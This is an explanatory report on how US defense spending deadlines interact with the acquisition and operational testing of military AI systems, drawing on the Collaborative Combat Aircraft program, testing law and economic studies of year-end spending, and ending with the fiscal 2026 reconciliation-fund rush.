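# Spending Deadlines and the Testing of Military AI in the United States

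## How defense money expires and where testing fits

The United States Department of Defense buys weapons, software and services with money that Congress makes available for a limited time. Once that time runs out, officials can no longer sign new contracts with what remains. Among the department's purchases are AI-enabled systems, its term for any hardware or software that works wholly or partly by artificial intelligence, from programs that sort images to uncrewed jets. Such systems need testing before troops depend on them. The budget calendar and the test range meet in one suspicion: an office whose money is about to lapse may settle for a worse system, or a weaker contract, than it would have chosen with six more months. Judging that suspicion takes some knowledge of how the money and the tests work. (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.)

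### How long the money lasts

An appropriation is a law that lets the Defense Department commit a certain sum for a certain purpose, such as buying aircraft. An obligation is a legally binding commitment of that money, usually made when a contracting officer signs a contract. Payment follows as the contractor does the work, sometimes over several years.

The expiry date is the deadline for obligating the money. An office that signs a contract on September 30, the last day of the federal fiscal year, has met its deadline even if the contractor has not built, delivered or tested anything. How long officials have to obligate the money depends on the kind of money.

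| Kind of money | What it mainly buys | Time to sign new obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Operation and maintenance | Civilian salaries, training, travel, upkeep | 1 year |
| Research and development | Design, prototypes, test work | 2 years |
| Procurement | Production items | 3 years |
| Navy shipbuilding | Ships | 5 years |

The U.S. Code sets the two-year life of research money. The Congressional Research Service (2023), the research staff of Congress, lists three years as the usual term for procurement money and five for ships. AcqNotes, an unofficial reference site, lists one year for operation and maintenance money. An AI system can use several of these kinds of money in turn, with research money paying for development, procurement money for production, and operating money for its use by a unit.

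Congress normally funds the whole cost of a finished item, such as a missile, in a single year, even if the factory needs several years to build it, but it funds research one year at a time. A program in development therefore faces a new expiry date every year until development ends.

Two rules make the deadline less strict. Under the U.S. Code, a contract for severable services (services that can be divided by time, such as a year of technical support) may begin in one fiscal year and end in the next, as long as it runs no more than twelve months. An office with operating money left in September can thus buy support that it will mostly use the following year. After money expires, according to AcqNotes, officials can still use it for five years to adjust or pay obligations they have already made; then the account closes. This lets them fix a hasty contract, within limits, but not buy something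 new.

### What a late budget does to the year

The fiscal year starts on October 1 whether or not Congress has passed a defense budget. If it hasn't, the department either operates under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds it at roughly the previous year's level, or goes without new appropriations and halts part of its work, which is called a lapse or "shutdown".

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026), fiscal 2026 began with a 42-day funding lapse on October 1, 2025. A stopgap then funded the department from November 12 to January 30, but barred it from spending fiscal 2026 money on new research and development programs or on faster production of existing weapons. After a second, short lapse, Congress passed full-year appropriations of $839.2 billion on February 3, 2026.

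An AI project that needed new-start money from that budget could not begin before February. A purchase that depended on one-year money and had to wait for the full-year law had 240 days left in the fiscal year. Officials had to fit the market research, competition and negotiation into those 240 days, or start them before they knew whether the money would come. Two-year research money lost the same four months, but out of twenty-four, so a late budget takes a larger share of the time available to spend one-year operating money.

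The department still had plenty of money in the meantime. It entered the year with $382.4 billion in older appropriations that had neither expired nor gone into contracts. It also held $152.3 billion in reconciliation funds, which Congress had provided in July 2025 outside the annual budget. Officials can legally obligate that money through fiscal 2029, but they rushed to commit it in 2026 because of an automatic 8.3 percent cut to whatever was still unobligated on October 1, 2026.

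### One aircraft, from requirement to fielding

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft is an uncrewed jet that the Air Force wants to fly beside its crewed fighters. Its AI-driven software takes direction from human pilots. The aircraft is a good example because its airframe and software have progressed at different speeds.

Every purchase starts from a requirement, a statement of what the military needs. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) reports that Frank Kendall, when he was secretary of the Air Force, based planning on an assumed 1,000 uncrewed aircraft, two for each of 500 advanced fighters, at about a third of a crewed fighter's price. In November 2025, a memorandum from the secretary of defense, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, made each military service responsible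 for its own requirements and ended the joint process that used to govern them. A council of senior officers still ranks the operational problems that the services share.

A program manager then writes an acquisition strategy for approval by the milestone decision authority, a senior official who can move a program to its next phase. In the Air Force, that authority has been moving toward officials who run a portfolio of programs. They took the title of portfolio acquisition executive on July 4, 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026). For the uncrewed jet, the service gave initial contracts to five companies in January 2024 and in April picked two of them, Anduril and General Atomics, to build test aircraft close to the production model. It planned to spend about $8.9 billion on research for the jet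 from 2025 through 2029.

Developmental testing comes next. Engineers look for faults and check the design against its technical specifications while changes are still fairly cheap. The program office and the contractor do most of this work, and the under secretary for research and engineering approves the plan for the largest programs under oversight. The first of the jets flew on August 27, 2025, less than two years after the program began. ASDNews' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Takes to Air for Flight Testing* (2025) lists airworthiness, flight autonomy and the integration of mission systems as what the flights test. By February 2026 the Air Force Test Center had moved on to weapons integration. A General Atomics prototype also crashed in the California desert shortly after takeoff. The company resumed flights about a month later, after safety and software upgrades, according to press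 reports collected by AIAA, the American society of aerospace engineers.

Operational testers check whether ordinary military users can do their jobs with the system in realistic conditions, against a realistic enemy. An uncrewed jet can meet every specification and still fail this test, for instance because the pilots flying with it in a dogfight cannot tell what it is about to do. The testers work apart from the people who built the system. According to the National Academies, this separation dates to the early 1970s, when Congress began to require reports on operational tests and the Pentagon told the services to give the work to commands independent of the developers. The Air Force, Army and Navy each have such a test agency.

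In 1983, Congress added a layer above them, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). It did so because rifles had jammed in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests embarrassingly, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, an advocacy group that favors strong testing.

The legal core is section 4171 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code. A major weapon program may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batches, until it has completed initial operational testing. Another section of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code explains what the small batches are for: they supply production-standard articles for the tests and let the factory build up speed. Section 4171 sets these further conditions:

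- The DOT&E director must approve the test plan in writing, including its projected funding, before operational testing starts.
- Afterwards the director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. Congress must have that report before the department makes its final decision to go past low-rate production.
- The contractor's employees may take part only in roles they would also have in combat.
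- A study based purely on computer modeling, simulation or program documents does not count.
- The program pays for the tests out of its own funds.

A companion statute on the list in DOT&E's *Legislation* requires survivability and lethality testing before full-scale production.

These protections have two limits that matter for AI. The production gate covers only major programs, those above certain cost thresholds or with a special designation, and many AI tools are too small to qualify. The gate also suits hardware better than software, because a manufacturer can limit production until a test is over, while software has no production rate to limit and can be copied at almost no cost.

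Department of Defense policy fills some of the gap left by the statute. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires operational testing across all acquisition routes, with trained operators and a system representative of the one that troops will get. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds rules for AI. An AI model draws its decision logic from training data, so testers cannot learn what it will do just by reading the code. They must hold back a set of test data that the developers never see, and programs must plan for more testing when the system or its surroundings change. The manual excludes generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature.

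The last step is fielding, when units receive the system for real use. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft is moving toward fielding in an unusual order. Air Force users practiced operating and supplying the jets in an April 2026 exercise, according to Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme* (2026). On June 17, the Air Force signed development and production contracts with General Atomics and Anduril for at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reported. Three firms were still competing to supply the primary autonomy software, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026). The Air Force had therefore committed to building the aircraft before anyone could know which main software would fly them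 or run an operational test of the two together. This may be a sensible way to buy, because the airframe and the software are separate products and competition can improve the software, but it makes the remaining tests more important.

### The faster routes

Major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. Since 2020 the department has offered six acquisition pathways, each with its own reviews and paperwork, and several exist mainly to deliver capabilities faster.

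The middle tier of acquisition is for prototyping or fielding a system within about five years, with fewer reviews than a major program gets. GAO looked at 23 of the most expensive middle-tier programs and found planned spending of at least $49 billion. The rules move test planning earlier by requiring a program to have a test strategy before it formally enters the middle tier, and DOT&E must approve the strategy if the program is on its oversight list. But GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that DOT&E staff said the services could use the middle tier to avoid some operational tests.

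On the software pathway, a program must deliver its first usable product within a year after the department obligates the funds, and new capabilities at least once a year after that. Testers are supposed to take part in development and watch each version, though the instruction includes the qualifier "as resources allow". A release may get a full operational test or a lighter assessment, depending on how much a mission relies on it. In March 2025 the defense secretary made this the preferred pathway for all software in weapon systems, which presumably includes much military AI.

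The department also has an urgent route for needs it can meet in under two years. By design, some of the evaluation on this route happens after deployment.

Two contracting tools often come up alongside these pathways, but they are types of contract that a program can use on more than one pathway. An other transaction agreement is a contract exempt from most of the ordinary procurement rules. Congress made the authority for prototypes permanent in the fiscal 2016 defense policy bill, and spending through it grew before leveling off, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes* (2025). Negotiators don't have to use the standard clauses, but they have to write in whatever data rights and test access the government will need. The other tool is the undefinitized contract action, a contract that both sides sign before they have settled the price and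 terms. Work can start at once, and the money committed at signing counts as obligated while the bargaining continues, which makes the tool attractive to an official whose funds are about to expire.

### Three pressures that look alike

Thin testing of a military AI system can have several causes, and public argument tends to run them together.

One pressure, which comes from appropriations law, is to obligate money by a deadline. It ends when officials sign a contract. Letting them keep unspent money for another year, known as rollover, would relieve it.

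The pressure to field a system by a date comes from commanders, political leaders and the fear of falling behind a rival. Letting unspent money roll over would not reduce that pressure. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF puts acquisition on wartime footing* describes an overhaul of the service's buying that "prioritizes the speed of delivery". The service also signed the production contracts for the uncrewed jets four months early. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the chief of staff, General Ken Wilsbach, spoke of "delivering this capability to our warfighters faster", which suggests that the contracts were signed early because of the fielding date rather than expiring money.

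The remaining pressure on testing comes from staff cuts, which can weaken it regardless of spending deadlines. A May 2025 order reduced DOT&E's staff, and GAO found that the office had less capacity for oversight afterwards. A program with plenty of time and unexpired money can still get a shallow review if nobody is left who understands it.

The three pressures sometimes reinforce one another. The clearest case is the software pathway, where the one-year deadline for delivery starts when the department obligates the money. An office that signs a contract on September 30 to use expiring funds therefore also commits itself to delivering by the following September. Still, evidence for one pressure is not evidence for another. To check whether expiring funds led to a shortcut, one can ask whether it would have happened if the money had no expiry date.

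### Four links between a deadline and harm

If a spending deadline makes military AI less safe or less useful, it does so through one or more of four of the decisions described above. No known study follows a purchase through all four, and each piece of evidence covers only some of them.

The purchase link is the deadline's possible effect on what the department buys. With weeks left, officials may favor purchases they can sign for quickly, such as an extension of an existing contract, a larger order of a familiar product, or a deal with a vendor whose paperwork is ready. These are not necessarily bad choices. An office may also have a good project ready for this moment, in which case the deadline determines only when it is funded.

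The contract link concerns what the seller must provide, which matters especially for AI because testers depend on things that only the developer has. The Department of Defense tells test organizations in its AI testing manual to help shape contracts so that they get access to training and validation data, the models, and the methods used to train them. Developers may regard all of that as trade secrets, and negotiating access takes time. If a contracting officer leaves out these terms to sign by September 30, the government can ask again later, but from a weaker position and probably at a higher price.

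Spending deadlines could affect how much testing happens, how realistic it is and who does it. A deadline for signing contracts affects testing only indirectly, since most testing happens after the signature. It can even help, because an earlier signature leaves more months for tests if the fielding date stays the same. Funding affects testing more directly. Programs pay for their own operational tests, so if a test is delayed, the funds set aside for it may expire first, and a program short of money can cut its test budget. These pressures matter more for AI because comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components even without a rush, as the Department of Defense's developmental testing office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*.

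The fielding link is the decision to put a system into use despite known gaps in the evidence. If the department sends a major program into operational use before the final production decision, section 4171 requires the DOT&E director to report to Congress "as soon as practicable" afterwards, but it does not require troops to wait for the report. Early fielding will sometimes be right, because a unit in danger can be better off with a half-tested system than with none. The pressure to field comes mostly from the fielding date. Expiring money affects the decision mainly through its earlier influence on the choice of system and the contract, which determine how much the official who approves fielding can know.

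## Economic studies of year-end spending

US agencies sign far more contracts in the last week of September than in an ordinary week, and economists have measured this well. It is harder to establish whether the late contracts are also worse. The best evidence comes from one paper, *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017), which examined six years of federal contract records along with quality ratings of large information technology (IT) projects. It did not study weapons tests or AI. Of the four links between a deadline and harm, the paper mostly addresses the purchase link, meaning what an office buys when its money is about to lapse. It also offers a little evidence on the contract link, from the number of bids and the way contracts set the price.

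### Why a sensible office ends up rushing

Spending can rise at the end of the year without anyone being lazy or dishonest. An office gets a fixed budget for the year and would struggle to get more money halfway through, so it keeps a reserve in case unexpected needs arise in later months. It loses any money it has not committed by September 30, which gives it a reason to spend what remains of the reserve before then.

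In an invented example, an office with $100 million holds back $15 million for an emergency that has a 50 percent chance of happening that year. If the emergency happens, the reserve was a good idea. If it doesn't, the office reaches September with $15 million left and its best projects already under way. The remaining options, perhaps extra licenses for software that few people use, are worth 70 cents per dollar spent. The office prefers 70 cents of value to returning the dollar, so it spends the money. The public gets $10.5 million of value for $15 million, a loss of $4.5 million. Since this happens in half of all years, the expected loss is $2.25 million a year.

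The formal version in the working paper, Liebman and Mahoney (2013), divides the year into two halves. Spending an amount x in either half is worth α·v(x). The function v rises more and more slowly, so each extra dollar buys a little less than the one before, and α is a random number for how pressing the needs of that half turn out to be. Once the office knows α₁, it chooses x₁ and x₂ to maximize

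α₁v(x₁) + E[α₂v(x₂)], subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ B,

where B is the budget and E means the expected value. On average, the office then spends more in the second half than in the first and gets less for each dollar. The two economists count a dollar as wasted when the value it adds, α·v′(x), is below λ, the cost to society of providing that dollar. By this definition a purchase can be wasteful even if the product works perfectly, so "waste" here does not mean "unsafe" or "untested".

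In a 2010 draft, Liebman and Mahoney distinguish two possible causes of lower quality in year-end spending. Offices may put off their lowest-priority projects until they know they have money left over. Or contracting officers may have too much work, since an office has no more of them in September than in March. The difference matters for military AI because a low-priority purchase may still have a sound contract, while an overworked contracting officer could sign for a system that troops badly need and leave out the terms that give testers access to its training data.

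### The September spike

A Senate subcommittee report on "Hurry-Up Spending" in 1980 blamed the year-end rush for vague contracts, limited competition, inflated prices and purchases that nobody currently needed. GAO found in 1980 and again in 1985 that agencies spent somewhat more in the fourth quarter than in the others. In 1998 it judged that reforms to planning and competition had probably eased the problem, but it could not check because too few agencies had filed complete quarterly figures for 1997. Liebman and Mahoney recount this history and report that when a master's student asked Defense Department contracting officers how to measure the quality of late purchases, they replied that "there is no practical way of weighing year-end spending."

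Once the government put its contract database online, researchers could measure at least the timing of spending. The database covers nearly all unclassified federal contracts, including 14.6 million from fiscal 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Liebman and Mahoney found that 8.7 percent of a year's contract spending fell in the last week, compared with 1.9 percent if spending were spread evenly. Spending in the last week was 4.9 times the average for the other weeks.

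The Defense Department accounted for 70 percent of the dollars, and its own last-week share was 8.6 percent, so the spike is not something that civilian agencies produced. But the share depends heavily on the product:

| What federal agencies bought, 2004 to 2009 | Share of the year's spending in the last week |
|---|---|
| Buildings and other structures | 28.6% |
| IT equipment | 14.9% |
| IT and telecom services | 12.3% |
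| Research and development | 5.3% |
| Guided missiles | 3.5% |
| Aircraft and airframe parts | 2.9% |
| Ships and small craft | 2.1% |

Weapons show very little surge, which the two economists attribute to long planning and to special rules that keep weapons money available for longer. A military AI product could belong in almost any of the lower six rows. For example, a tool that sorts intelligence reports is an IT service, while an uncrewed jet is an aircraft. On these figures, the sorting tool is far more likely to have a contract signed in the last week of September.

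The spike has several innocent causes. Agencies can plan a September signing months ahead, and for large contracts they practically have to. They may also put off purchases that can wait, such as repainting a building, until they are sure of the money. Washington Technology's *Contract modifications skyrocket with end of fiscal year* (2018) describes several September changes to defense contracts, including an extension of work on a missile defense contract from 2008 and a $40.2 million upgrade to an Air Force satellite control network. The writer thought officials would probably have made the changes eventually, though he also called the rush an unhealthy way to operate.

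Congress adds to the spike by passing budgets late. In the 2000 to 2009 data, a ten-week delay was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in September's share of the year's spending, from a base of about 15 percent. The relationship was nearly the same for defense alone. The fiscal 2026 defense budget arrived almost 18 weeks into the year, which would have added about 1.6 points if the old pattern held. This effect is noticeable but small relative to the spike, most of which would occur even if budgets passed on time.

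Federal law also prohibits some of the purchases that people associate with year-end spending. An agency may spend money only on a genuine need of the year for which Congress provided it, so an office cannot use this year's leftover money to buy next year's fuel. Only 0.7 percent of fuel spending fell in the last week of the fiscal year.

A former contracting officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney that he got a call every September 30 at 9 p.m., after the fiscal year had ended in the East, asking whether he could use some money in the three hours he had left. In their 2013 paper, they reported a matching 75 percent increase in last-day spending on small contracts in the Pacific time zone. The online appendix to their 2017 article gives the same estimate, but with a wider margin of error that makes it no longer distinguishable from chance.

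### The ratings of $130 billion in IT projects

To find out whether late purchases are worse, the two economists used a quality score that covered many agencies. It came from the IT Dashboard, a public website that the federal government opened in June 2009 to track its major IT projects. Their sample has 686 projects with $130 billion in planned spending. They counted a project as a year-end project if its first contract dated from the last seven days of September, reasoning that the first contract fixes most of a project's structure.

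Each project has an overall rating from 0 to 10, based on three scores. The cost score falls as actual cost moves above or below planned cost, and the schedule score falls as milestones slip. For the third score, the agency's chief information officer (CIO), its top IT official, grades the risk that the project will miss its goals from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk). The Dashboard converts that grade to the 0-to-10 scale and averages the three scores, but if the CIO's score is lower than the average, the CIO's score becomes the overall rating. For example, a project that is exactly on time and on budget scores 10 for both cost and schedule. If the CIO grades it 2, which converts to 2.5, the three scores average 7.5 but the overall rating is 2.5.

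In the raw data, 48.7 percent of the money in year-end projects went to projects rated in the bottom two of five bands, compared with 8.6 percent in the rest of the year. Counting projects instead of dollars narrows the gap to 10.6 percent against 5.7 percent, or 10 of 94 year-end projects and 33 of the other 577. These counts exclude the Justice Department, which the economists treated separately. The 48.7 percent figure therefore comes from ten projects, some of them very large.

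*Use it or lose it* (2017), the American Economic Association's short summary of the published article, gives 25.79 percent as the share of last-week projects in the lowest category. But in the working paper, the corresponding 25.8 percent is a share of dollars, and the share of projects is 8.5 percent.

Year-end projects might differ from others in ways unrelated to the rush, so Liebman and Mahoney ran regressions to account for such differences. They used an ordered logit, a method for outcomes that can be ranked but have no natural unit, and weighted projects by spending. They began with no controls, then added controls for the year the project started, the agency, and the project's type and phase. In every version, year-end spending had higher odds of a lower score, at 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds for the rest of the year. The version with all the controls produced the largest figure.

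The working paper's abstract gives this result as "2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to be below the central value", which is how it is usually quoted. That wording is slightly loose because the regressions estimate odds, which grow faster than probabilities. Going from a 50 percent chance to an 80 percent chance quadruples the odds but raises the probability by only 60 percent. The estimate also covers lower scores anywhere on the scale, not only those below the middle. The 2017 article's abstract omits the range and describes year-end IT projects as having "substantially lower quality ratings".

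When every project counts equally regardless of size, the odds of a lower score are about 1.8 times as high for year-end projects. For the smaller half of projects, those under $62 million, the estimate is similar but too imprecise to rule out no effect. On the plain 0-to-10 scale, year-end spending rates about one point lower. In the 2017 appendix, where the margins of error allow for similarities between projects within an agency, that one-point drop is about twice its standard error, which is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Year-end projects probably do receive lower ratings, but the size of the difference is much less certain than the range of 2.2 to 5.6 suggests, because that range comes from changing the controls and does not include the statistical error around each estimate.

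The two economists also tested other explanations for the drop. One is that the weakest contracting officers may also be the ones who leave their contracts until September. The economists therefore compared projects within the same contracting office, which they could identify for 275 projects. The drop was about the same size, but it was statistically clear only in the version that ignores project size. Another explanation is that CIOs may rate a project lower because they remember the rush in which it began. If so, the drop should be larger where the CIO was already at the agency at the time. The economists were reassured to find a drop under both long-serving and newer CIOs. The estimate was larger for the long-serving ones, as this explanation predicts, but both estimates are so rough that the difference may mean nothing.

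The Dashboard also covered only projects still running in 2010. If agencies had already canceled the worst year-end projects and finished the best ones from other months, the true gap is wider than the measured one. A statistical correction for this gives a wider gap, but it is also imprecise.

Splitting the rating into its parts shows that the entire effect comes from the CIO's judgment. Year-end projects were not measurably later than others or further from their planned cost. Program offices can reset their milestones after missing them, so the schedule and cost scores may not reflect problems that a CIO knows about, and Liebman and Mahoney lean toward this explanation. CIOs also had some reason to grade honestly, since contractors would protest an unfair low mark and a high mark for a failing project would be embarrassing. Still, the main evidence that year-end spending is worse is officials'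 opinions about risk.

### The Justice Department and the value of rollover

If expiring money causes the year-end rush to spend, the rush should not occur at an agency whose money does not expire. The Justice Department provides an approximate test. In 1992 it obtained special authority to move a limited amount of unspent money into a fund for IT and related projects, where the money stays available for up to five years. It moved $1.8 billion into the fund between 1994 and 2006.

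At other agencies, 12.1 percent of IT spending fell in the last week of the year, compared with 8.5 percent of other contract spending. At Justice, the shares were 3.4 percent for IT and 9.3 percent for other contract spending. Justice's other spending spiked as usual, so the difference is unlikely to come from something general about the department, such as better planners. This is good evidence that rollover can reduce a year-end spike in spending.

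The evidence on quality is very weak by comparison. Only one of Justice's 15 projects on the Dashboard began in the last week, and it had the highest rating of the 15. The 2013 paper reports a statistically significant difference from other agencies but warns about the small numbers. With the more cautious standard errors in the 2017 appendix, the difference remains significant in some versions of the comparison but not in others. Whatever the statistical method, one project is too few to show much about year-end quality. The American Economic Association summary's claim that Justice "uniquely maintains project quality" is therefore too strong.

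To estimate the value of rollover across the government, the two economists fitted their model to the observed spike in spending and drop in ratings, then let the simulated agency keep its unspent money. With rollover, the agency could get the same value from a budget 13 percent smaller. A different formula for how quickly extra spending loses value gave a gain of 20.5 percent in 2013 and 16 percent in the 2017 appendix. These figures are much larger than the 2.25 percent loss in the $100 million example, in part because an agency with savings from last year can also spend more freely when an urgent need turns up early. The weakness of the ratings also affects these figures, because the model treats the drop in ratings as a true measure of lost value.

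This depends on Congress letting the agency keep what it saves. If Congress subtracts each saved dollar from the next budget, the agency gains nothing by saving and will spend the money in September as before. But the agency doesn't need to keep the money for long. In the simulations, a one-month grace period captures 41 percent of the full gain, and a four-month one captures 90 percent.

Congress provides the Pentagon's research money every year and leaves it available for two years, which works much like a twelve-month grace period. The model therefore implies, though the economists do not say so, that research money should already have nearly all the benefit of rollover, and that the reserve problem should be concentrated in one-year operating money. The low last-week share for research and development, 5.3 percent, fits with this.

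### Rollover without relief: Britain

Liebman and Mahoney's 2010 draft listed Britain among the places that had tried rollover "with apparent success". Baumann (2019) examined the British figures in *Putting It Off for Later* and disagreed. The government began letting departments carry unspent money forward in fiscal 1998–99, but the year-end spike stayed roughly the same. His plain-language account, also titled *Putting it off for later*, covers March spending from 1990 to 2014, which included periods of no rollover, full rollover and restricted rollover. Capital spending in the final month was above the monthly average in every year after the reform. An earlier working paper by Baumann puts final-month capital spending at 1.91 times the average month for the United Kingdom and 3.06 times for Northern Ireland.

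He had two more objections to the reserve model. If offices save against uncertainty, those with the least predictable needs should have the biggest spikes, but in Northern Ireland between 2008 and 2013 the departments with the most predictable needs had the biggest. And for the model to produce spikes as large as those he observed, departments' needs would have to be many times harder to predict than inflation or unemployment, which is implausible for most government offices.

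Baumann himself attributes the year-end rush to procrastination. Spending money well takes effort, which officials put off, and their managers judge them at the end of the year partly on whether they used the budget. Rollover would do little to change that. He suggests instead a charge on spending that rises through the year, so that the same budget buys less in March than in the previous summer.

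The British and American findings are hard to reconcile. Britain changed its rules for everyone at once, which left no comparison group, whereas Justice is a single department with a fund reserved for certain kinds of purchase. British departments may also have doubted that the Treasury would let them keep their savings permanently, and the rules did later become stricter. The reserve model and procrastination could each explain the behavior of different offices, but they have different implications for military AI. In the reserve model, the deadline leads officials to fund weak projects. If officials are procrastinating, the project may be a good one, and the deadline makes them sign for something they would otherwise have delayed for another six months. Liebman and Mahoney concede that a deadline could have this benefit, which their model leaves out.

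### Bids, prices and contract terms

Evidence on the contracts themselves is more relevant to AI testing. In the US data, agencies were no more likely to skip competition in the last week of the fiscal year than at other times, but the competitions they did hold more often drew a single bid. The 2013 paper puts the increase at 1.7 percentage points, on a base of 20 percent, and the 2017 appendix revises it to 1.3 points. This modest increase is consistent with officers leaving competitions open too briefly for a second company to prepare an offer.

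The share of contracts that reimburse a company for its costs also fell, by about three percentage points. Such contracts often need extra approvals, which may be hard to get in September. The shift could suit a familiar product, since a fixed price protects the government from overruns. It could be a poor fit for an AI system whose requirements are still changing, though nobody has tested that. The 2013 paper also reports a small rise in contracts that pay by the hour, which officers tend to use when they have no time to write exact requirements, but in the revised figures that rise is too small to distinguish from chance.

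None of the studies measured workload directly, for example by counting the contracts each officer handled. Fewer bids and simpler pricing are what one would expect from overworked staff, but Liebman and Mahoney say they cannot tell how much of the fall in ratings comes from workload and how much from offices saving their weakest projects for last.

Researchers can study competition much more closely in Ukraine, because its government has required agencies to use one online platform where every bid is visible. Klymak and Baumann (2022), in *Paying over the odds at the end of the fiscal year*, used records of 10.79 million purchases from 2017 to 2021. In December, when the Ukrainian fiscal year ends, agencies completed 79 percent more purchases than in an average month but spent only 34 percent more, so much of the increase came from small purchases. The average purchase drew 1.39 bidders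 in December, compared with 2.22 in January. Only 8.4 percent of December purchases were above the value at which the law requires an online auction, less than half the usual share.

Prices rose as well. Before each purchase, the agency publishes the price it expects to pay, and companies' bids in December were at least 1 percent higher relative to that estimate than in an average month. The drop in the number of bidders explains only part of this, since prices were also higher among purchases with the same number of bidders. The researchers then used a neural network to infer each company's costs from its bids, and estimated that sellers added about 7.5 percent to their margin on the less competitive purchases. This estimate depends more on modeling than the 1 percent figure does.

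Prices tended to rise most for goods that vary between sellers, making offers hard to compare. AI systems are an extreme example. However, the Ukrainian rules exempt military orders from some of the reporting, and a higher price does not show whether a product works. US military suppliers also know when the spending deadline falls. Klymak and Baumann quote one, Atlantic Diving Supply, which holds a trade show "timed to capture the spending increase" before September 30. Government buyers can also hinder each other. In *Do governments crowd out governments?*, Baumann and Klymak used British embassies to study whether agencies that rush to spend at the same time compete for the same few suppliers. The question also applies to the Pentagon's offices, which share one deadline, particularly where few companies can do the work.

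### How far this carries over to military AI

The quality result depends on 686 projects, of which 46 belonged to the Defense Department and accounted for 11.5 percent of the spending. The 2013 paper gives no separate result for these 46, which were 6.7 percent of the projects. If they started in the last week at the same rate as the whole sample, only about six were year-end projects, far too few to support a conclusion about the Pentagon. The economists had already removed the largest Defense project, worth $45.5 billion, because it would have dominated every result weighted by spending. Removing it was the cautious choice, since it had an above-average rating and did not begin in the last week, so keeping it would have widened the year-end gap.

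The project ratings date from March 2010, about 14 years before the Pentagon issued its manual on testing AI. Many of the projects were finance, personnel or record-keeping systems, and about 40 percent were already in routine operation.

The larger difficulty is that CIOs grade how a project is managed rather than how well its product works. Under the instructions, they consider whether the project has plans for its risks, clear and controlled requirements, proper oversight of the contractor, a good record on cost and schedule, and qualified staff. A CIO can judge all of this from reports and meetings, whereas operational testers have to watch troops use the system. A well-run project can therefore earn a 5 even if its image classifier mistakes farm trucks for missile launchers in fog, and a classifier that works can come from a project with messy paperwork. Poor management probably makes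 a bad product more likely, and weak control of requirements leaves testers unsure what to test against, but no one has measured how well these ratings predict test results.

A year-end rush might harm AI purchases more than the average IT project. The drop in ratings was steepest among the largest projects, and Liebman and Mahoney suggest that complexity may be the cause, since less can go wrong with a routine off-the-shelf system. Military AI is seldom routine. But much of it starts with research money, which can be spent over a longer period and shows only a small year-end surge. The year-end effect is therefore most likely to appear in AI software that a unit buys as an ordinary IT service with one-year operating money. Such purchases are also often too small to fall under the legal production gate.

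The reserve model also has an odd implication for the reconciliation funds. Each dollar still unobligated on October 1, 2026 lost only 8.3 cents. Under the model, an office whose only available projects were worth 70 cents per dollar spent should therefore have accepted the cut and waited for a better project, unless its officials expected someone higher up to take the rest of the money.

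## The rush to commit $152 billion in fiscal 2026

Pentagon officials obligated about 97 percent of the $152 billion in reconciliation funds by September 30, 2026, three years before the legal deadline, to avoid an automatic 8.3 percent cut. The money included roughly $11 billion for AI, autonomy and drones, making this the most direct case so far of a spending deadline bearing on military AI. The public record mainly covers the link between the deadline and purchases, with a few details about contracts.

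### One fund, several totals

Officials and reporters have put the size of the fund at between $150 billion and $157 billion, mostly because they count different things. The law's defense title provided $156.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent* (Liang and Flatoff, 2026) divides this into $152.3 billion for the Pentagon and $3.9 billion for nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy. The Pentagon's spending plan (Department of War, *FY 2026 Mandatory Funding Allocation Plan*) also counts $1 billion from another part of the law for investment under the Defense Production Act, which brings its total to $153.3 billion.

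The different totals can distort comparisons. A senator who uses the largest official total would put half the money at $78 billion, while a Pentagon official who uses the department's own total would put it at $76 billion.

### How five years became seven months

The armed services committees asked for a detailed spending plan by August 2025. According to Federal News Network's *DoD plans to spend entire $152 billion from reconciliation bill in one year*, the Pentagon missed that date and later sent a classified plan for about $90 billion of the money. On February 3, 2026, ten Democratic senators objected to the classification, saying that barracks improvements and personnel benefits were hardly secret.

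The White House had expected to spend $113.3 billion in fiscal 2026 and the rest over the following years. The unclassified plan that reached Congress in February moved almost everything into fiscal 2026. Its summary table lists $1.8 billion in fiscal 2025, $151.5 billion in fiscal 2026 and nothing in the next three years. According to the plan, officials would speed up only "if that can be done without sacrificing effectiveness".

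Some entries in the plan don't match its summary. For example, the text on critical minerals assigns $2 billion of a $5 billion line to fiscal 2027, while the table shows nothing for that year. An entry on a new missile schedules a contract change with Boeing for early 2027. Officials may have moved the totals forward before the program offices had worked out how to reschedule the work.

A 1985 deficit-control law gave program offices a reason to hurry. Roll Call's *DOD spent record fiscal 2026 funds at breakneck pace in final weeks* (2026) explains that under this law, the government cuts certain mandatory funds that agencies have not yet obligated and uses the savings to reduce the deficit. The White House budget office set the year's rate for defense at 8.3 percent. A program office could still legally sign a contract in October 2026, or in 2028, but it had to obligate the money before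 October 2026 to avoid the cut.

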